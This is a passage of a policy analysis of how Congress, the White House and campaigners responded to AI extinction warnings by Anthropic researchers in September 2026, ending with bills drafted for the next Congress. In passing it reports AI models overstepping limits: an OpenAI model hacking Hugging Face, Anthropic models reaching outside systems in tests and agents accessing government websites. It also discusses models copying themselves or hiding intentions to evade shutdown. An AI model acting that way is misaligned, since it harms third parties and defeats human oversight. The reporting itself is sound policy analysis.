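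Hinton's figure does not fit that comparison well. Reagan and Gorbachev could be nearly certain that a nuclear war would destroy both their countries, but a leader who believes superintelligence has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity may take that risk if the likely alternative is losing to a rival. Krueger's estimate of more than 50 percent would make the nuclear comparison much stronger, but Sanders would find that estimate far harder to present as the view of leading experts.

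## Washington after the Anthropic warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, five days after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In his post, which The Daily Wire quotes at length, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, but he gave no odds.

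Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade," he wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until they reach superintelligence. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning the resulting systems.

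Coxon's warning covered about four years and gave no probability, while Hubinger's covered ten years and put the probability at "more than 10 percent". That figure is only a minimum, so Hubinger could have meant 11 percent or 60. Journalists soon blended the two warnings. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) attributed Hubinger's ten-year period to Coxon. Taken literally, the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the odds that AI could kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger made.

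Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the next day, and said the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it. Hubinger gave a number and was also a senior employee who had not quit, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

### Alarm without odds

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cited a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who had answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI. All were Democrats except Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran, who are Republicans. The count included 17 Democratic members of Congress, fewer than one in ten Democrats there, although the article said that "pretty much the entire Democratic Party" had lined up behind Coxon. Solender reported in Axios that week that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, were calling for urgent action.

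| Member | Party | Response to the warnings | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Ted Lieu | Democrat | alarm, no odds | a "kill switch" for advanced AI |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran | Republican | wants "prudent policymaking" because "we need AI to flourish" | the same bill, with Lieu |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego | Democrat | alarm, no odds | a bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna | Republican | alarm, no odds | a special session on AI |
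| Sen. Ted Cruz | Republican | cites Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent | a bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune |
| Sen. Amy Klobuchar | Democrat | "we need to act now and not wait" | the same bill |
| Rep. Ro Khanna | Democrat | alarm, no odds | certification of new models, criminal penalties, a new agency |
| Rep. Pramila Jayapal | Democrat | quotes "kill us all" | shut down dangerous models and remove executives |
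| Sen. Chris Murphy | Democrat | "blind race to build a death machine first" | none reported |

The only odds in these responses are Musk's, which Cruz repeated on *The View*. No member of Congress is known to have repeated Hubinger's figure, and none seems to have given their own, though some of the dozens who posted may have done either without reporters noticing.

Members instead quoted the warnings as admissions by the industry. Sanders said that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future, Common Dreams reported. Richard Blumenthal had done much the same in 2023 when he read an old blog post by Sam Altman aloud. An admission may serve a politician better than a percentage, because listeners can understand why a company's staff would be reluctant to make one, but may ask how anyone calculated a percentage.

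### What the proposals would do

Lieu and Moran wrote their bill before Coxon resigned. It would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Lieu said in 2024 that before legislating he would need to know which danger a law was meant to prevent, and this bill specifies one. A shutdown order should work on a model that runs on its developer's own computers. It would be much less effective against a model that had copied itself elsewhere, or one capable enough to hide its intentions until it was too late to shut it down, which is closer to what Hubinger feared.

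Luna asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session. The House was in recess that week and due back the next, so she was in effect asking for more days in session. Johnson instead planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers.

Gallego's select committee had support in the House, where Lieu had privately pitched the idea to Democratic leaders. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that a House committee would have subpoena power and that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was leading the push with Lieu. Some Democrats resisted because they sat on committees that already handled AI. Select committees usually investigate and leave other committees to write bills, but this one could ask Hubinger questions that senators never asked Yoshua Bengio in 2023, such as how he arrived at his odds and how much a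 particular law would lower them.

Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, the Senate majority leader, were drafting the bill with the best prospects. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that it would make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, called this a duty of care and added that the draft would let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

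A duty of care would give the odds a legal use. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under that test, Hubinger's 10 percent and a loss of eight billion lives would make almost any precaution reasonable, including not building the system. Andrew Ng's odds of less than 1 in 10 million for one route to extinction work out to fewer than 800 expected deaths, which would still justify a good deal of testing. If the bill passed and a regulator tried to enforce the duty against extinction risk, the company's lawyers would probably dispute the probability first.

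### The president, the Speaker and the Pentagon

On September 10, as President Trump left Dallas, reporters asked whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Constantin. He said he was concerned about losing the AI race, and estimated that the United States led China by about a year.

Trump had not given odds, and someone who thought the chance of extinction was small but real could also say it did not concern them. Four days later he went much further, calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His estimate of the US lead over China also complicates his argument. If the United States is a year ahead, it could slow down for a few months and keep its lead, provided China does not speed up.

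Johnson told reporters on September 15 that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that companies should slow down if they wanted to. But Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, had written that developers carry on despite the danger partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. Such companies may want to slow down together but be unable to do so alone. Agreeing to slow down together also has legal risks. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Within days, four paying chatbot users filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,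 2026).

Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the president's use of the word "hoax", though he too wanted rules to start with the industry.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that the warnings were little more than a fear of data centers and of change, wrapped in well-written tweets. The Korea Daily, citing Bloomberg, reported that he warned against a cyclical "doom loop" and thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government would contain the risks. Marks, by contrast, blamed competition for the haste. Michael was not a neutral observer of Anthropic, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and the company had sued. He said at the time that his department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

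### A Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong

The senior Democrat on one congressional committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," speaking to Solender on condition of anonymity. The lawmaker said that people who bring extreme predictions to Capitol Hill usually undermine their own credibility.

This is only one person's view, but it is a rare glimpse of what members may say in private while their colleagues post in public. It is also a problem for anyone who, like Hubinger, thinks the chance is above 10 percent. They can say so and lose some listeners, or understate it and mislead all of them. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible.

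The same lawmaker, who rejected the prediction, supported a select committee, partly because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI when the new panel could do the work. Members terrified by the prediction could vote for the same committee.

### Marketing before a share sale

Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and some critics called Hubinger's post fear marketing meant to make the company's product sound powerful. The Daily Wire called the episode "an op". It argued that Anthropic wanted rules that would shut out competitors, and noted that Coxon had worked there for only a few months. It also cited a researcher who found that three of the first people to repost Coxon worked for nonprofits funded on the advice of a body that directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups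 ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published by the Washington Examiner, raises similar suspicions.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down might be how fast their companies were spending money. They asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

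The marketing theory does not fit Coxon well. According to Solender, Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would have hurt the company just before it sold its shares. AI stocks fell worldwide on September 14, after industry leaders called for a slower pace. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build, which is an unlikely way to attract investors. The nonprofits' quick response also has a more ordinary explanation. Tallinn has long worried about AI, so it is unsurprising that he funded groups that share his worry and that those groups noticed a resignation from Anthropic within minutes.

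The suspicion is more plausible for executives. A company that spends heavily to keep up with its rivals would save money if everyone slowed down, and a company that already runs extensive safety tests would suffer less from a law that required them. These incentives are a reason to check executives' claims, but they do not show that the claims are false. The Daily Wire similarly said that people should take the concerns seriously even if those raising them had selfish motives.

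Using existing laws is harder than Wimbish and Dayen's question implies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, mostly penalises companies after they cause harm, as it did under Lina Khan.

### Campaigners who had briefed Congress

Many offices had heard the argument before Coxon made it. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction since mid-2025. That total includes staff, so it does not show how many members heard the case in person. ControlAI also says it has helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials.

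The group's leaders describe the approach in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour). They think the most natural way to win an international ban is to help officials and the public understand the danger, and they estimate that about $50 million a year would give them a real chance of success within a few years. In its annual report, ControlAI (2026) promised to expand in the United States and set up in the remaining G7 countries.

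The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign in April to convince ordinary people that superintelligence could end human civilisation. One of its leaders, the founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that there was now plenty of research and that the field needed people to explain it. He appeared in a widely shared video with Sanders and in a documentary trailer that had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

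ControlAI's summary of its case relies on the fact that Nobel laureates, leading experts and even the heads of AI companies are worried, and it gives no odds. Most members who spoke up in September argued the same way. The briefings may have prepared them to do so, or they may have followed Coxon, who framed his post as a report of what insiders believe. The briefings persuaded few members to support a ban. Apart from the Sanders and Casar bill, the main proposals would let companies build superintelligence if their systems passed the tests. ControlAI does not support Sanders's moratorium on data centers because it thinks a moratorium would not address the risk of extinction.

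### Four days, then the election

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the election. Dozens of AI bills were already pending in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared House committees over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the floor.

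On September 10, Gold reported that the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee that Cruz chairs, was not part of the talks and soon objected publicly (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal ones were weak.

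Thune said on September 15 that he would see whether the bill got "any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by the next morning the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut". Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on September 29 that their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month.

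Congress held few hearings on AI. Common Dreams quoted a critic who pointed out that the Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled none for the next four months. Sanders had arranged a closed briefing with Geoffrey Hinton for September 16, and Josh Hawley's subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo on September 30.

The White House moved faster than Congress. On September 19 Trump announced an "AI Force" and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord includes much of what the Senate had failed to pass.

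### The number and the summer's security incidents

Washington was already nervous before Coxon resigned. In July an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Axios' *The AI twilight zone* described the capital as "already rattled" by the hack. Lieu's bill, Sanders's proposed ban, and a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan all predate the resignation.

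Coxon's resignation probably made slow talks among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune urgent, but LaCasse overstated its role in writing that it had largely motivated them. Companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft two days after his post, and Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill that had passed committee in the previous Congress. OpenAI added to the pressure when it contacted congressional offices on September 9 to ask for safety legislation.

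Hawley's response shows the effect of the incidents most clearly. He sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due October 1, and said his subcommittee planned to investigate. He could have written the same letter if Coxon had never posted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers in an open letter to Senate leaders. They called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" and gave no odds.

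In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a test, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites. Late in the month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release a new one. The news from OpenAI came between Trump's "hoax" post and the accord, so it may have influenced him more than anything Hubinger said. But the companies had also offered to slow down by then, and nobody outside the White House can tell which influenced him more.

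Hubinger's number probably had little effect on its own. Amodei had given 25 percent at an event in Washington a year earlier, and Musk had given Cruz up to 20 percent inside the White House. Neither drew a comparable response, though both figures were higher than Hubinger's stated minimum (Amodei's was not specifically for extinction). But by September 2026, a researcher had quit in protest, colleagues had backed him publicly, AI agents had broken into real computers, and members of Congress faced an election in which voters were already angry about data centers.

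### The midterms

AI was prominent in the campaign, but extinction was only part of the reason. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents told pollsters that AI and data centers had weighed heavily or decisively in how they voted. The question combined the two, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about superintelligence could give the same answer. Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans the same question about extinction before and after September 8, so it is unclear how much the warnings changed public opinion.

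AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups favouring tighter rules. Two of those groups tried to defeat eleven candidates, all of whom lost. The groups may not have caused these losses, since they could have picked opponents who were already in trouble, and Democrats won both houses of Congress that night. Local ballot measures give better evidence of what voters disliked. In ten states, 40 of 41 measures on data centers went against the industry, though a vote against a data center is little evidence of the voter's view of human extinction.

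### Bills for the next Congress

By December 4 Congress had not passed an AI safety law, but the proposals had become much more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-wrote the toughest of them, said in September that he hoped warnings like Coxon's would help his colleagues understand the need to act.

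| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests the models | government staff inside the companies | independent organisations | independent organisations |
| Control over release | models must meet government standards | companies need approval first | no binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

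None of the three would override stronger state laws, as the Senate draft in September would have done. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would let regulators limit how fast companies improve their models and require human oversight of that work, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as the first bill to deal directly with self-improvement, the danger that Coxon and Hubinger had stressed. If the September warnings influenced legislation, the influence is clearest in SAFE's provisions on self-improvement. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate would be of little help in setting a speed limit, because regulators would need to know how fast is too fast.

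The choice of testers revives the argument over Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a LessWrong post by ethanelasky (2026), says some draft rules for independent testers would exclude groups that are nonprofits, have recently hired from AI companies, or take money from funders linked to those companies. The writer feared that this could exclude METR, which grew out of a project Christiano started. Such rules would guard against conflicts of interest but could also exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests.

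Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors who published theirs in December were mostly preparing for the next session. Democrats will then control both houses, and the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) covers their plans. Trump can still veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules.

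The administration's task force on superintelligence has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues wrote that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Trump might accept a version of the bill, although he has said that AI needs no guardrail except himself.

Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Trump signed it in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028. Hubinger's figure for the risk of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, comes to at least 1 percent a year, or at least 1.5 percent during the wait. He did not say the risk was evenly spread, and Coxon, who expected the danger by 2030, would presumably put more of it in those 18 months.
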